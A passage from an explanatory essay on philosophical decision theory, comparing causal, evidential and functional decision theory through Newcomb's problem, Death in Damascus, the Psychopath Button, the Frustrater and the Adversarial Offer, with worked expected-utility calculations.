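Right-handers earn 0.1 × 100 + 5 = $15 on average, and left-handers earn 0.5 × 100 = $50. This time every room contains the same amount, and anyone could have got $105 by pressing the winning button with her right hand. Right-handers fall short of that by $90 on average and left-handers by only $55. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, two-boxers always get the most their room allows and one-boxers always fall $1,000 short. So if we judge agents by how close they come to the best result open to them, CDT does well with the boxes and badly with the buttons. A defender of CDT can answer that each right-hander still did $5 better than she would have done by pressing the same button with her left hand. But the defender can no longer explain the right-handers' lower earnings by saying that their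 rooms contained less money.

Lewis did not think he had refuted the one-boxers. He asked whether both sides could at least agree that a good enough predictor could make rationality unprofitable, whatever rationality turns out to be. He imagined a predictor who changes sides and announces that he will now leave the million only for people he expects to choose irrationally by the standards of EDT. The announcement has to be convincing, but Lewis showed that it can't then be true. If EDT counts either choice as irrational, the million goes to the people expected to make that choice, so EDT must count it as rational after all. If EDT ranks the choices equally, neither is irrational and nobody gets the million. Taking both boxes is then better by the extra thousand, so the choices aren't equal.

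A follower of EDT can never expect the act she considers rational to leave her much poorer than the alternative, because that expectation would change which act she considers rational. A follower of CDT can expect this, and in Newcomb's problem she does. The result is what Lewis called a standoff, in which one-boxers can treat foreseeably ending up poorer as a sign of error and two-boxers can refuse to, without either side being inconsistent.

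### Whether the problem is fair

The two-boxers' reply can sound like a complaint that the game is rigged. Greene thinks one version of this complaint, that the predictor rewards irrationality, is false. The predictor rewards people it expects to take one box, and the two sides disagree about whether taking one box is irrational.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar point in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which defends a theory of that name. Under this theory, an agent asks what would happen if her decision rule gave one answer or another, and in Newcomb's problem she takes one box. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that some problems are unfair. For example, a predictor could reward everyone who follows "alphabetical decision theory", the rule of choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet, and punish everyone else. We can attribute the rule's success there to a quirk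 of the problem, because we already know that the rule gives bad answers nearly everywhere else. Two-boxers can't dismiss the success of one-boxing in the same way without assuming that one-boxing is irrational.

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a problem is unfair if it rewards or punishes agents for their decision procedures, but not if it rewards or punishes them for predictions of their acts. Greene similarly holds that a test of decision theories may not pay people according to which theory they follow. We learn nothing about CDT if a demon kills everyone who follows it, just as we learn nothing about a flu treatment if someone poisons the patients who receive it. Newcomb's problem meets Greene's requirement because the predictor pays a million to anyone it expects to take one box, including someone who takes one box out of superstition.

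Yudkowsky and Soares also give a more demanding condition for fairness, which the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz quotes and examines in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). A problem is fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her actual and counterfactual behaviour "in the dilemma at hand". Yudkowsky and Soares claim that their theory does at least as well as CDT and EDT on all such problems.

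Schwarz objects that "depends" is ambiguous in this condition. If it means evidential dependence, Newcomb's problem is fair, but EDT will then often do better than functional decision theory. If it means causal dependence, two-boxers will deny that the problem is fair, because what an agent gets also depends on the contents of the opaque box, which she does not control. Schwarz sees a third reading on which functional decision theory outperforms its rivals in many fair problems, but he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares have tailored that reading to their theory.

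A test isn't unfair just because its payoffs depend on something the agent can't causally control. Whether a raincoat is worth wearing depends on the weather, which the wearer doesn't control, and nobody thinks that choosing a raincoat is an unfair test. Newcomb's problem differs because the million goes almost entirely to one-boxers, whereas rain falls equally on people with and without coats. Two-boxers must therefore be objecting to this systematic difference in what people have to choose from. One-boxers answer that the difference comes from the agents themselves, since the predictor is responding to what they are like. The meaning of "fair" doesn't settle whether a test of rationality should take such a difference into account.

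### No theory earns most everywhere

Even if everyone agreed that Newcomb's problem was fair, it would be only one problem. A broader standard would require that a theory's followers never do worse than anyone else in any fair problem. *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) describes how to construct a difficult case for any theory X. The agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and this time she can take only one. She knows that whoever set up the boxes left the opaque one empty if X permits taking it, and put $2,000 inside if X does not.

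1. If X permits only the transparent box, its followers get $1,000, and someone who takes the opaque box gets $2,000.
2. If X permits only the opaque box, its followers get nothing, and someone who takes the transparent box gets $1,000.
3. If X permits either, the opaque box is empty. Followers of X sometimes get nothing, while someone whose theory permits only the transparent box always gets $1,000.

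In each case, some other theory does better than X. We could patch X with a special instruction for this problem, but the patched theory is a new theory, and we can use the same method to construct a problem where it does worse than another theory.

Skalse points out that the causal reply to the taunt doesn't help here, because the boxes have the same contents for everyone. The problem also doesn't need a predictor, only someone who can work out what X permits, which followers of X must be able to do anyway. It may even pass Greene's test, since what a person gets depends on which box she takes and on what X permits, not on whether she follows X.

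Skalse considers the reply that followers of theory X and followers of another theory don't face the same problem. Their surroundings and observations are identical, but if they know which theories they follow, they will expect to make different choices, so their beliefs differ when they choose. If agents face the same problem only when all their beliefs match, no follower of another theory has earned more than a follower of X on the same problem.

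A drawback of this reply is that it may also exclude Newcomb's problem. Someone who knows she follows EDT can predict that she will take one box and infer that the million is there, while someone who knows she follows CDT can infer that it isn't. By the proposed standard they face different problems, so the one-boxers' taunt has no basis. Two-boxers may welcome that result, but anyone who wants to use earnings in Newcomb's problem against CDT can't accept it.

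Another reply is that X can be right to permit only the transparent box, because its followers then get $1,000, and they would get nothing if X permitted only the opaque box. On this view, someone who follows a different theory and takes the $2,000 hasn't made a mistake either. Skalse observes that what is rational in the same situation would then depend, oddly, on which theory one already follows.

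A theory that did badly in ordinary decisions about work or medicine would still be a bad one, despite the recipe. But the recipe does mean that we can't tell from a single problem which theory earns most overall. We need a range of problems and a weight for each, and people can disagree about the weights. If we weight problems by how often they occur, Newcomb's problem will count for very little, because, as Schwarz says, it practically never arises in a world like ours.

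### Putting success first

Greene thinks decision theorists should accept that such comparisons are needed and make them properly. He compares the decision theorist to a pharmacologist, who develops treatments and then measures their effects. On what he calls a success-first view, theorists judge a theory by its results and turn to principles and axioms afterwards.

He takes the idea partly from the economist Thomas Schelling. Two people in separate rooms each say "heads" or "tails", and both win a prize if they say the same. Standard game theory gives them no reason to prefer either answer, so they should pick at random and will win half the time. In practice a large majority say "heads", so players win much more often. Schelling thought that if players need some rule to do better than chance, the best available rule is rational, even if nobody can derive it from axioms.

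In an experiment, the independent variable is what the experimenter changes while holding other causes fixed. Greene attributes the disagreement over Newcomb's problem to the two sides choosing different independent variables. If we change only the act and leave the contents of the boxes as they are, taking both boxes makes people $1,000 richer. If we change the theory people follow before the predictor examines them, theories that favour taking one box make people much richer. Both findings are about causal effects, so someone who cares only about those effects can still favour taking one box.

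The experiments are imaginary, so Greene has to say what would happen in them. He notices that in Nozick's original description the agent merely has enormous confidence in the predictor. Her confidence could be misplaced, so we can't infer from it what anyone would earn. We can conclude that one-boxers end up rich only if we suppose that her beliefs are accurate and that she has no limits on her ability to calculate.

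The smoking lesion shows that the success-first view differs from EDT. People's decision theory doesn't affect whether they have the lesion, so with the numbers used earlier, a fifth of them get cancer whatever theory they follow. People whose theory permits smoking average 10 − 20 = −10, and people whose theory forbids it average −20. EDT's followers therefore do worse than CDT's with the lesion, although they do better in Newcomb's problem.

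How badly CDT does in Newcomb's problem depends on how the predictor works. Sjölander compares the theories by imposing each on a whole population and calculating what people earn. Let Δ be the amount by which imposing CDT instead of EDT raises the probability that the predictor expects someone to take both boxes. The EDT population earns more than the CDT population if Δ is greater than the small prize divided by the large one, which is 0.001 here. If the predictor studies people's eye movements or brain activity, and stays 99% accurate whichever theory is imposed, Δ is 0.98 and EDT's followers are $979,000 better off per head. If it uses only age, sex and education, imposing a theory changes none of these, so Δ is 0 and CDT's followers are $1,000 better off per head. This second predictor could also have been very accurate before a theory was imposed, if education strongly influenced which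 theory people adopted. The predictor's accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine which theory's followers earn more.

Greene accepts a similar limit. If the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, nothing she does, including adopting a theory, can affect it. An experiment on such a case would test whatever produced the agent, not her rationality.

The success-first view is also hard to turn into a rule that people could follow. Edward McClennen's resolute chooser, who sticks to her plans, will take one box if she resolved to do so before the prediction. But in the usual version of the problem, she first hears of the predictor when she is already facing the boxes, too late for a resolution to help. Meacham proposes following the strategy you would have chosen for yourself using your initial credences, before you had any evidence. Greene objects that if we measure strategies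 by their causal effects, the answer depends on how likely you would have thought it that the prediction was still to come. With a nearly perfect predictor, you should take one box only if that probability was above about 0.001, and Greene sees no clear way to say what it was. He concludes that no existing success-first theory is fully satisfactory, and he suspects that none could be best in every suitable experiment.

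### What counts as doing well

In his review, Schwarz makes a more basic objection to judging theories by success. He doubts there is a plain fact about which agents do better. Suppose a blackmailer will ruin you unless you pay $1, and nothing you do now will affect how anyone treats you later. A follower of CDT pays and escapes ruin. A follower of functional decision theory refuses, because people who refuse are less likely to receive such threats, and she faces ruin. Followers of CDT do far better if we compare people already in this situation, but followers of functional decision theory may do better over their whole lives, since they will meet fewer blackmailers.

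Schwarz agrees that it can make sense to count whole lives, as an engineer would when trying to build a successful agent. But the result still depends on the environment, since someone might offer good options to followers of CDT and bad ones to everybody else. It also depends on what the agents want. In one of his examples, a woman and her clone are under arrest, and the clone will make the same choice as she does. If both stay silent they serve one year each, and if both confess they serve five. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. Two selfish followers of CDT both confess, because confessing shortens one's own sentence whatever the other does. But suppose each cares about the other's sentence as much as her own. If the other stays silent, staying silent gives a total of two years and confessing gives ten. If the other confesses, the total is ten either way. Followers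 of CDT who care about each other in this way can therefore stay silent and serve one year each.

This is an incomplete defence of CDT. A test of the decision rule has to hold preferences fixed, and the clones still serve five years if their preferences are selfish. But the example does show that good results over a lifetime may be due to an agent's values as much as to her decision rule, so if an engineer built agents that prospered, that would not by itself show which rule is correct.

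A reader objected that some of Schwarz's comparisons involve impossible situations. For example, if a predictor never errs and both boxes are transparent, a follower of CDT will never see a million in front of her, so there is no point in asking how well she would do if she did. Schwarz answered that his predictors are fallible, which makes such situations rare but possible. He granted that selfish followers of functional decision theory often do better on average across a population. But he preferred to compare how theories do across a wide range of decision problems, however the agents came to face them. CDT generally does better on that test, though he admitted he couldn't prove it was the right one.

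People who favour taking one box often argue that it wins and treat winning as a neutral standard, but winning can mean several things. If it means avoiding sure losses, many theories and beliefs pass, and the two sides disagree about whether one-boxers suffer a loss in Newcomb's problem. If it means having a good record, one-boxers have the better record, but two-boxers expect this to continue and explain it by what was already in the rooms. A record is also a guide to new cases only if the same causes are at work in them, and we need other grounds for believing that they are. If a theory wins when it agrees with our firmest judgements about cases, we are again appealing to intuition rather than measuring performance.

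The natural remaining candidate is expected earnings, but these depend on probabilities, and EDT and CDT differ about which probabilities to use. Sjölander notes that one might take EDT's implicit measure to be expected utility given the act, and CDT's to be the expected utility that the act would bring about. In Newcomb's problem, each theory passes by its own measure and fails by the other's. He adds that both measures evaluate acts, so neither compares the theories themselves.

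A one-boxer might reply that nobody thought avoiding sure losses was enough, and that the point of talking about "winning" is to make us ask which outcomes are real possibilities. With a nearly perfect predictor, almost nobody leaves with $1,001,000, so that outcome deserves little attention. This reply is sensible if the relevant possibilities are those likely given one's choice. But two-boxers think the relevant possibilities are those consistent with what is already in the box, and for someone whose box is full, $1,001,000 is one of them. Alternatively, we could broaden "winning" to include fitting one's beliefs to the evidence and taking good advice. The word would then cover most of what anyone means by rationality, so we could no longer use it to test theories of rationality.

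This puts CDT in a better position than Maximin was in with the tennis bets. Someone who follows Maximin already accepts that having less money in every state is worse, and her two refusals leave her with less in every state. A follower of CDT can accept all four figures in the table of earnings and deny that $11,000 should be compared with $990,000. She can even agree that, before the prediction, it would have paid her to become a one-boxer, since that is a judgement about which disposition to acquire. Comparing the groups is the right test if we want to know how to build or educate people who will meet a predictor that responds to their training, and CDT does badly on it. For someone already facing the boxes, low earnings are a fault in the rule only if that comparison is also the right measure of her choice, which is what one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about.

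## Death in Damascus and the Psychopath Button: advice that turns against itself

A follower of CDT who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem can stand by her choice, because taking both still has the higher expected utility once she is certain that she will do so. In some other problems with a predictor, she has no choice that she can stand by, because as soon as she becomes certain that she will perform one act, another has a higher expected utility. Philosophers call this decision instability.

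Gibbard and Harper (1978) give an early example in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, and Death finds him there the next day. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. Gibbard and Harper then suppose the man knows that Death fills in an appointment book weeks ahead, using highly reliable predictions, and that a person dies if and only if the book correctly states which city he will be in.

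Suppose that survival is worth 100 to the man and death 0, and that the book is right 99% of the time about people who stay and about people who flee. Let q be his credence that the book says Aleppo. Nothing he does now can change the book, so CDT uses q as it stands:

U(stay) = 100q

U(flee) = 100(1 − q)

His deliberation could then go as follows.

1. Death's surprise makes him 70% confident that the book says Aleppo. Staying is worth 70 and fleeing 30, so under CDT he should stay.
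2. He becomes certain that he will stay. The book is probably right about him, so q falls to 0.01. Staying is now worth 1 and fleeing 99, so he should flee.
3. He becomes certain that he will flee, and q rises to 0.99. Staying is now worth 99 and fleeing 1, so he should stay, and the second step begins again.

Throughout, the man values his life and trusts the book as much as he did at the start. Only his belief about what he will do has changed, and it changed because he followed CDT's advice. EDT doesn't lead to these reversals because it uses the probability of each appointment given each act. Both acts are therefore worth 1 at every step, and he may do either.

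### The Psychopath Button

The man in Damascus will almost certainly die whatever he does, so a reader may have no firm view about what he should do. *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated* (Solomon, 2025) quotes a case, published by the philosopher Andy Egan in 2007, in which one option is safe. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He thinks the world would be much better without them, but he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and he would much rather live among psychopaths than die.

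| | Paul is a psychopath | Paul is not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −100 | 10 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 |

Pressing the button wouldn't make Paul a psychopath, but it would be strong evidence that he already is one. Suppose his credence that he is a psychopath is 0.95 given that he presses and 0.05 given that he refrains. If s is his present credence that he is a psychopath, then

U(press) = 10(1 − s) − 100s = 10 − 110s

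U(refrain) = 0

If Paul is certain that he will refrain, s is 0.05 and pressing is worth 10 − 5.5 = 4.5, so he should press. If he is certain that he will press, s is 0.95 and pressing is worth 10 − 104.5 = −94.5, so he should refrain. Under EDT, pressing is worth −94.5 and refraining is worth 0 however certain he is about what he will do, so he should refrain.

Critics draw two objections to CDT from this case. Egan objects that CDT gives the wrong verdict. Paul starts out fairly sure that he isn't a psychopath, so CDT favours pressing. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that if Newcomb's problem doesn't refute CDT, Egan's cases don't either, because a causal theorist who ignores the evidence that taking one box would provide can, by the same reasoning, ignore the evidence that pressing would provide. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, has no strong intuition about whether Paul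 should press, and can see why a causal theorist might say yes. He is more troubled that Paul will regret whatever he decides as soon as he has decided, an instability that Newcomb's problem lacks.

### Options that survive being chosen

An option is ratifiable if it still has the highest expected utility under CDT once the agent is certain of choosing it. In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable. Paul has no ratifiable option, and neither does the agent in Death in Damascus.

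Jeffrey, whose theory became EDT, came to think that agents should take account of how they will see their options after deciding. A strict rule based on this idea would forbid choosing any option that isn't ratifiable. But then Paul may neither press nor refrain, and he has to do one or the other. Under a milder rule, agents choose a ratifiable option if there is one and otherwise use some other standard, such as EDT. Paul refrains under this rule.

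Spencer and Wells also reject the milder rule, using an example from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. An agent picks one of three shells, and a reliable predictor has already put money under them.

| | Predicted J | Predicted K | Predicted L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell J | $1 | $0 | $0 |
| Shell K | $0 | $9 | $10 |
| Shell L | $0 | $10 | $9 |

If the agent is certain that she will take K, L looks better by a dollar, and vice versa. If she is certain that she will take J, she expects $1 under J and nothing under K or L. J is therefore the only ratifiable option, and the milder rule requires her to take it. Yet if she is confident that she won't take J, she thinks it is almost certainly empty, while K and L are worth about $9.50 each. Spencer and Wells conclude that being ratifiable doesn't make an option any more worth choosing.

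### Letting deliberation settle

Skyrms also worked out a less drastic repair in a 1990 book. Arntzenius adopts it, as does Joyce in *Regret and Instability in Causal Decision Theory* (2012). On this view, rational agents keep deliberating after CDT's first answer and act only once they have used all the freely available relevant information, including what they can learn about the world from their own inclinations. Solomon describes the process in four steps.

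1. Calculate each option's expected utility with your current credences.
2. Become somewhat more confident that you will choose the option that comes out best.
3. Adjust your credences about the world to match.
4. Repeat until nothing changes.

Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, writes the second step as a formula for two options, in which the credence in an act changes at a rate proportional to its advantage over the other:

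dP(A₂)/dt ∝ EU(A₂) − EU(A₁)

In Paul's case, let c be his credence that he will press. His credence that he is a psychopath is then s = 0.95c + 0.05(1 − c) = 0.05 + 0.9c, so U(press) = 10 − 110(0.05 + 0.9c) = 4.5 − 99c. Suppose he starts certain that he will refrain, and at each round raises c by half a percentage point for every unit by which the utility of pressing exceeds that of refraining.

| Round | Credence in pressing | Credence in being a psychopath | Value of pressing |
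|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0% | 5% | 4.5 |
| 1 | 2.3% | 7.0% | 2.3 |
| 2 | 3.4% | 8.0% | 1.1 |
| 3 | 4.0% | 8.6% | 0.6 |
| Limit | 4.5% | 9.1% | 0 |

As Paul leans towards pressing, he thinks it more likely that he is a psychopath, and pressing looks worse to him. He stops where pressing is worth exactly as much as refraining. At that point 10 − 110s = 0, so his probability of being a psychopath is s = 1/11, and 4.5 − 99c = 0, so his probability of pressing is c = 1/22, or about 4.5%. If he starts out inclined to press, his probability of pressing falls to the same value.

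In the version of Damascus described above, the resting point is a credence of one half in each city. Khan considers a version where survival is worth 10 and fleeing costs 1. Staying is then worth 10q and fleeing 9 − 10q, so the man comes to rest at q = 0.45. If the book is 99% reliable, his credence that he will flee is about 0.45 as well. (Khan gives 0.474, which does not follow from these payoffs.)

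Arntzenius shows that a resting point always exists if there are finitely many acts and states and if small changes in an agent's credences make only small changes in how she revises them. This is because any continuous map from a suitable space to itself leaves at least one point unmoved (Brouwer's fixed point theorem). There can be several resting points. With the three shells, an agent could come to rest certain of taking J, or evenly divided between K and L. Arntzenius adds that an ideally rational agent will be at the resting point with the highest utility, which in this case is the one between K and L. His theory therefore avoids the mistake of leading her to take J.

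### What the resting point tells Paul to do

At the resting point, Paul's two options are equally good under CDT, so he may do either. The 4.5% is his confidence that he will press, not an instruction to press with that probability, for example with a random device. Khan explains that Joyce allows such a mixed act if the agent has a suitable device. In Skyrms's framework, the agent can only press or refrain, and he stays undecided.

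Arntzenius also rejects the random device. People hardly ever have one, and someone who did would face a different problem with many more options. He tentatively suggests that a mixed decision consists of the credences an agent has in her acts at the end of deliberation. We could then use decision theory to assess those credences, but not to determine which acts are rational. He admits that this is odd. It is also a serious drawback in a theory of choice, because Paul wanted to know whether to press the button.

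If Paul treats the two options as a tie and picks one, the instability comes back. If he picks pressing, he knows before he acts what he is about to do, so his credence that he is a psychopath rises to 0.95 and the value of pressing falls back to −94.5. If he picks refraining, the value of pressing goes back up to 4.5. So the repair stops the endless reversals during deliberation but doesn't give Paul an act he can endorse once he has chosen it. It also leaves pressing permissible, which anyone who shares Egan's intuition will find hard to accept.

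The causal theorist has a partial reply, because CDT's advice depends on how bad dying is. For someone certain of refraining, pressing has positive value only if dying is less than nineteen times as bad as success is good, since 0.95 × 10 = 0.05 × 190. If dying were worth −1,000, pressing would be worth 9.5 − 50 = −40.5 to such a person, and refraining would be ratifiable. Readers who feel sure that Paul must not press may be thinking of death as much worse than −100, in which case CDT gives the same verdict.

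### The Frustrater

Spencer and Wells designed a case that doesn't depend on how bad death is. An agent may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. The boxes hold $100 between them, and a reliable predictor called the Frustrater has already divided it to spite her.

| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| Box B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
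| Envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

Spencer and Wells think she should take the envelope. If each dollar is worth one unit of utility, CDT never allows this. Whatever she believes about the prediction, the expected utilities of the two boxes add up to 100, so at least one is worth 50 or more. Yet if the Frustrater is right 90% of the time and divides its errors evenly, people who take a box average 0.05 × $100 + 0.05 × $50 = $7.50.

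Deliberating for longer makes no difference. The envelope is always worse than one of the boxes, so her credence in taking it falls to zero, and she ends up with equal credence in taking A and B. She then values each box at $50, although she knows that people who take one usually get nothing. Two-boxers in Newcomb's problem could say that they chose in rooms with less money. That excuse isn't available here, because every room has $40 in the envelope and $100 in the boxes.

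The case also has an everyday version that doesn't require anyone to read the chooser's mind. A commuter can drive home on highway A or highway B, or take the ferry. One highway is slightly faster than the ferry, and the other is much slower because most drivers have chosen it. The commuter thinks that other commuters reason as she does, so whichever highway she picks is probably the crowded one. Taking the ferry therefore seems sensible.

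### Playing safe

Solomon replies that people favour the envelope because they dislike risk, and that risk was already a source of trouble for expected utility theory. He combines CDT with Buchak's risk-weighted theory, which gives extra weight to worse outcomes. Take the risk function r(p) = p² and an agent who thinks there is a 1/2 chance that the Frustrater predicted the envelope and a 1/4 chance that it predicted each box. For her, box A is worth

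50 × (0.75² + 0.25²) = 31.25

and so is box B, so she takes the envelope.

Causal theorists who accept that risk aversion can be rational can adopt the risk-weighted theory and take the envelope. Those who think it is irrational can say that preferring the envelope is the same mistake as having the Allais preferences. Solomon concludes that, either way, the Frustrater case only combines two old problems.

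He makes a similar point about the button, using utilities ten times as large as Paul's. On Paul's scale, if Paul is 95% confident that he isn't a psychopath and has the same risk function, pressing is worth −100 + 110 × 0.95² = −0.725. Paul therefore refrains, and he still prefers to refrain once he is certain that he will refrain.

The envelope isn't stable in this way. If the agent is certain that she will take it, she is 90% confident that each box contains $50, and box A is worth 50 × (0.95² + 0.05²) = 45.25, so she would rather have a box. If she deliberates until her credences stop changing, all three options are worth 40 to her, and Solomon calculates that her credence in taking the envelope is about 85%. So a risk-averse causal theorist may take the envelope but doesn't have to, as Solomon accepts. An argument that she must take it would have to cite how little people who take boxes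 usually get, and causal theorists have already rejected that kind of evidence.

Risk aversion probably doesn't explain the whole intuition. Suppose the envelope contains only $20. With r(p) = p², at least one box is worth 25 or more to her whatever she believes, so she will never take the envelope. But people who take a box still average $7.50, and anyone who wanted the $40 envelope because of that average should want this one too. A more risk-averse agent could take it, but the argument from average earnings doesn't depend on how risk-averse she is.

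Solomon himself discusses a case from Ahmed (2014) where risk aversion doesn't help. The man in Damascus can toss a coin to choose his city, and Death can't predict the toss. Ahmed thinks he should obviously use the coin and even pay for it, since people who use it survive half the time and others almost never do. At his resting point, however, the man values both cities and the coin at 50, so under CDT he won't pay anything to use the coin. Risk aversion changes nothing, because all three options are equally risky as he sees it. Solomon suggests that indifference may be right. The coin halves the man's chance of dying if he was about to pick the wrong city, but raises it from zero to one half if he was about to pick the right one. That reasoning treats the two possibilities as equally likely, and Ahmed would deny that they are for a man who knows how good the predictor is.

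In another case, from Spencer (2021), instability costs the agent money in every state. She can enter Room 1 and receive $35, or enter Room 2 and face the Frustrater. A risk-neutral follower of CDT expects that in Room 2 she would take a box and average $7.50, so she enters Room 1, even though she could have taken the $40 in Room 2. As with Rhoda and the refused bonus, she foresees that she would abandon the better plan.

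Solomon argues that a risk-averse causal theorist would take the envelope in Room 2 and so has no reason to avoid the room. The argument works only if she can count on taking the envelope. Suppose she is at the resting point that Solomon calculates, and treats her 85% credence as her chance of taking it. She then has about a 13% chance of leaving Room 2 with nothing. With the risk function r(p) = p², she values the room at about $30, so she still chooses the $35. Causal theorists can use the replies to other sure-loss cases, such as adopting a plan at the outset or denying that a loss spread over time is irrational.

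### Where the fault lies

The agent's beliefs about herself may cause some of the instability. If the man who was 70% confident that the book said Aleppo trusted the book, he must also have been about 70% confident that he would flee. Yet CDT told him to stay. Someone who knows that he follows CDT shouldn't have that combination of beliefs, and Arntzenius says that an ideally rational agent would be at a resting point all along. On this view, the early reversals happen because the agent's beliefs ignore available evidence. This can't explain all of the instability, because Paul's beliefs at the resting point are consistent and well supported, and no change to them would let him be certain of an act and still find it best.

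Some philosophers, including Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi, doubt that people can assign credences to their own acts while deliberating about them. If they are right, Paul can't go through the rounds in the table. But before he presses, he will still learn what he has decided, and he will then have the same reason to stop. Bales (2020), in *Intentions and instability*, argues that the mistake is in how we describe the problem, and that Egan's objection fails if an agent's options are intentions rather than the acts she intends.

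The bad outcome in Damascus can fairly be blamed on the situation, since every choice goes badly. Followers of EDT die there as often as followers of CDT, and no rule could save them without something like Ahmed's coin. The other cases can't be explained this way, because Paul loses nothing by not pressing the button, and anyone who wants the $40 in the envelope can take it.

That leaves CDT's rule, whose output changes its own input under act-state dependence. When an agent learns that she will perform an act the rule permits, her credences about the world change. EDT avoids this loop because it uses credences conditional on each act, and these normally stay the same when she learns which act she will perform. The loop needn't be a defect in itself, since agents ought to respond to evidence, including evidence about themselves. It becomes a problem when, whichever act the agent learns she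 will perform, CDT does not permit that act.

Spencer and Wells therefore restrict CDT's authority. They hold that a quantity such as causal expected utility can guide an agent only if she can know which option maximises it and could still know this after learning that she will choose that option. They call this stable access. Followers of CDT have it in Newcomb's problem but not with the Frustrater. Spencer and Wells conclude that when an agent lacks stable access, facts about causal expected utility have no bearing on what she ought to do. This explains why CDT seems to fail in some problems and not others, but a full theory would also need a replacement for CDT in the cases where it has no authority.

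Supporters of functional decision theory want a more thorough change. *Cheating Death in Damascus* uses Ahmed's coin to argue that CDT's dependency hypotheses leave out some of the ways the world depends on an agent's decision. A causal theorist will answer that the missing dependence isn't causal, which brings back the two sides' disagreement over Newcomb's problem.

### Foreseen regret

Arntzenius bases his objection on what he calls Piaf's maxim, after Edith Piaf's song about regretting nothing. According to the maxim, someone who can tell in advance that she will regret what she decides is not fully rational. He supports a related principle by imagining a friend who shares your beliefs and values and then learns something more. The friend is not allowed to tell you what she learned, but she can tell you what to do, and you should surely follow her advice. If your future self differs from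 you only in knowing more, you should trust her in the same way.

The maxim also causes trouble for EDT. Arntzenius describes a Newcomb problem with $1 in one box and either $10 or nothing in a second. Mary types in her choice and sees what the boxes contain before the choice is carried out. With a predictor that is right 90% of the time, EDT values the second box alone at $9 and both boxes at $2, so she asks for the second box alone. But whether she sees $10 or nothing, she will wish she had asked for both, and she knows this when she types. A follower of EDT therefore can't use foreseen regret against CDT without explaining why it doesn't count against EDT here.

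Causal theorists can answer that foreseen regret is no sign of irrationality when it comes from evidence that the choice itself provides. At Paul's resting point there is a 1/22 chance that he will end up about to press, and will then value pressing at −94.5, and a 21/22 chance that he will end up about to refrain, and will then value pressing at 4.5. The average is 0, which is what pressing is worth to him now, so he doesn't expect to value it any more or less later, on average. He will have regrets only because he gets the bad news about pressing when he has chosen to press, and the good news when he has chosen to refrain. A friend who knew whether Paul was a psychopath could give him advice worth following, but a friend who knew only what he had just decided would always advise him to do the opposite, and would withdraw that advice as soon as he took it.

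This is a good defence of CDT as a claim about which acts are rational. On that claim, whether Paul's act is rational depends on his credences at the time, so the verdict can change once he learns what he will do. The defence is less convincing for CDT as advice, since a person who asks what to do usually wants an answer that she can accept and then act on. Paul's regrets are also very unequal, at 94.5 if he presses and 4.5 if he refrains. The causal theorist can reply that these figures use the probabilities given each act, which CDT sets aside, but most people in Paul's position would want to know the figures before choosing. Besides regret, followers of CDT can lose money, as in the Adversarial Offer, where a seller uses the same kind of prediction to profit from them.

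## The Adversarial Offer and XOR Blackmail: losing money to a predictor

Followers of CDT who face the Frustrater usually miss out on the $40 in the envelope, but they don't pay anybody. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a similar problem in which they do. In the Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Both believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75. The buyer is risk-neutral and has no coin or other random device that she can't predict. The table shows his net gain in dollars.

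| | Predicted box 1 | Predicted box 2 | Predicted neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Buy box 2 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Buy neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three out of four buyers find their box empty. A box costs $1 and returns 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average, so the buyer's expected loss and the seller's expected profit are both $0.25. A buyer who follows EDT uses these probabilities and buys nothing.

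CDT uses the buyer's credences about a prediction he can no longer affect. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be his credences that the seller predicted box 1, box 2 and neither, so that p₁ + p₂ + p₀ = 1. Box 1 contains money unless she expected him to buy it, which has probability 1 − p₁, and likewise for box 2. So

U(box 1) = 3(1 − p₁) − 1 = 2 − 3p₁

U(box 2) = 3(1 − p₂) − 1 = 2 − 3p₂

These add up to 4 − 3(p₁ + p₂) = 1 + 3p₀, which is never less than 1. At least one box is therefore worth $0.50 or more to him, while buying nothing is worth $0. CDT therefore requires him to buy a box whatever he believes about the prediction.

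The same arithmetic led the expected utility maximiser to accept at least one of the tennis bets. But unlike her choice of bet, which was no evidence about who would win the match, the buyer's choice of box is evidence that the box is empty. He accepts this as soon as he has paid his dollar, when he values the box at 75 cents.

### What exploitation adds to low earnings

In Newcomb's problem, followers of CDT earn less than followers of EDT, but the predictor can't profit from them. A two-boxer who expects the opaque box to be empty won't pay more than $1,000 to take part. In the Adversarial Offer, the buyer hands over money he could have kept by saying no. Oesterheld and Conitzer think this is a more serious charge than low earnings. They grant that no theory can earn the most in every problem, but recipes like Skalse's give no general way to make a theory's followers lose money they could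 have kept by walking away.

The two-boxers' usual excuse, that they had less money in front of them, also fails here. People who buy nothing tend to face more money than buyers, since the seller has usually filled both boxes for them and only one for a buyer. But they don't take any of that money. They come out ahead because they keep their dollar, which buyers could have done too.

Exploitation also weakens the reply that problems where CDT does badly are too rare to matter. Nobody has much reason to stage Newcomb's problem, which can cost the organiser a million dollars, so someone could admit that CDT does badly there and still expect to lose almost nothing by following CDT. But the seller in the Adversarial Offer expects to profit, so anyone who can predict followers of CDT well enough has a reason to seek them out and make the offer, even if she follows CDT herself.

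### Opting out on Monday

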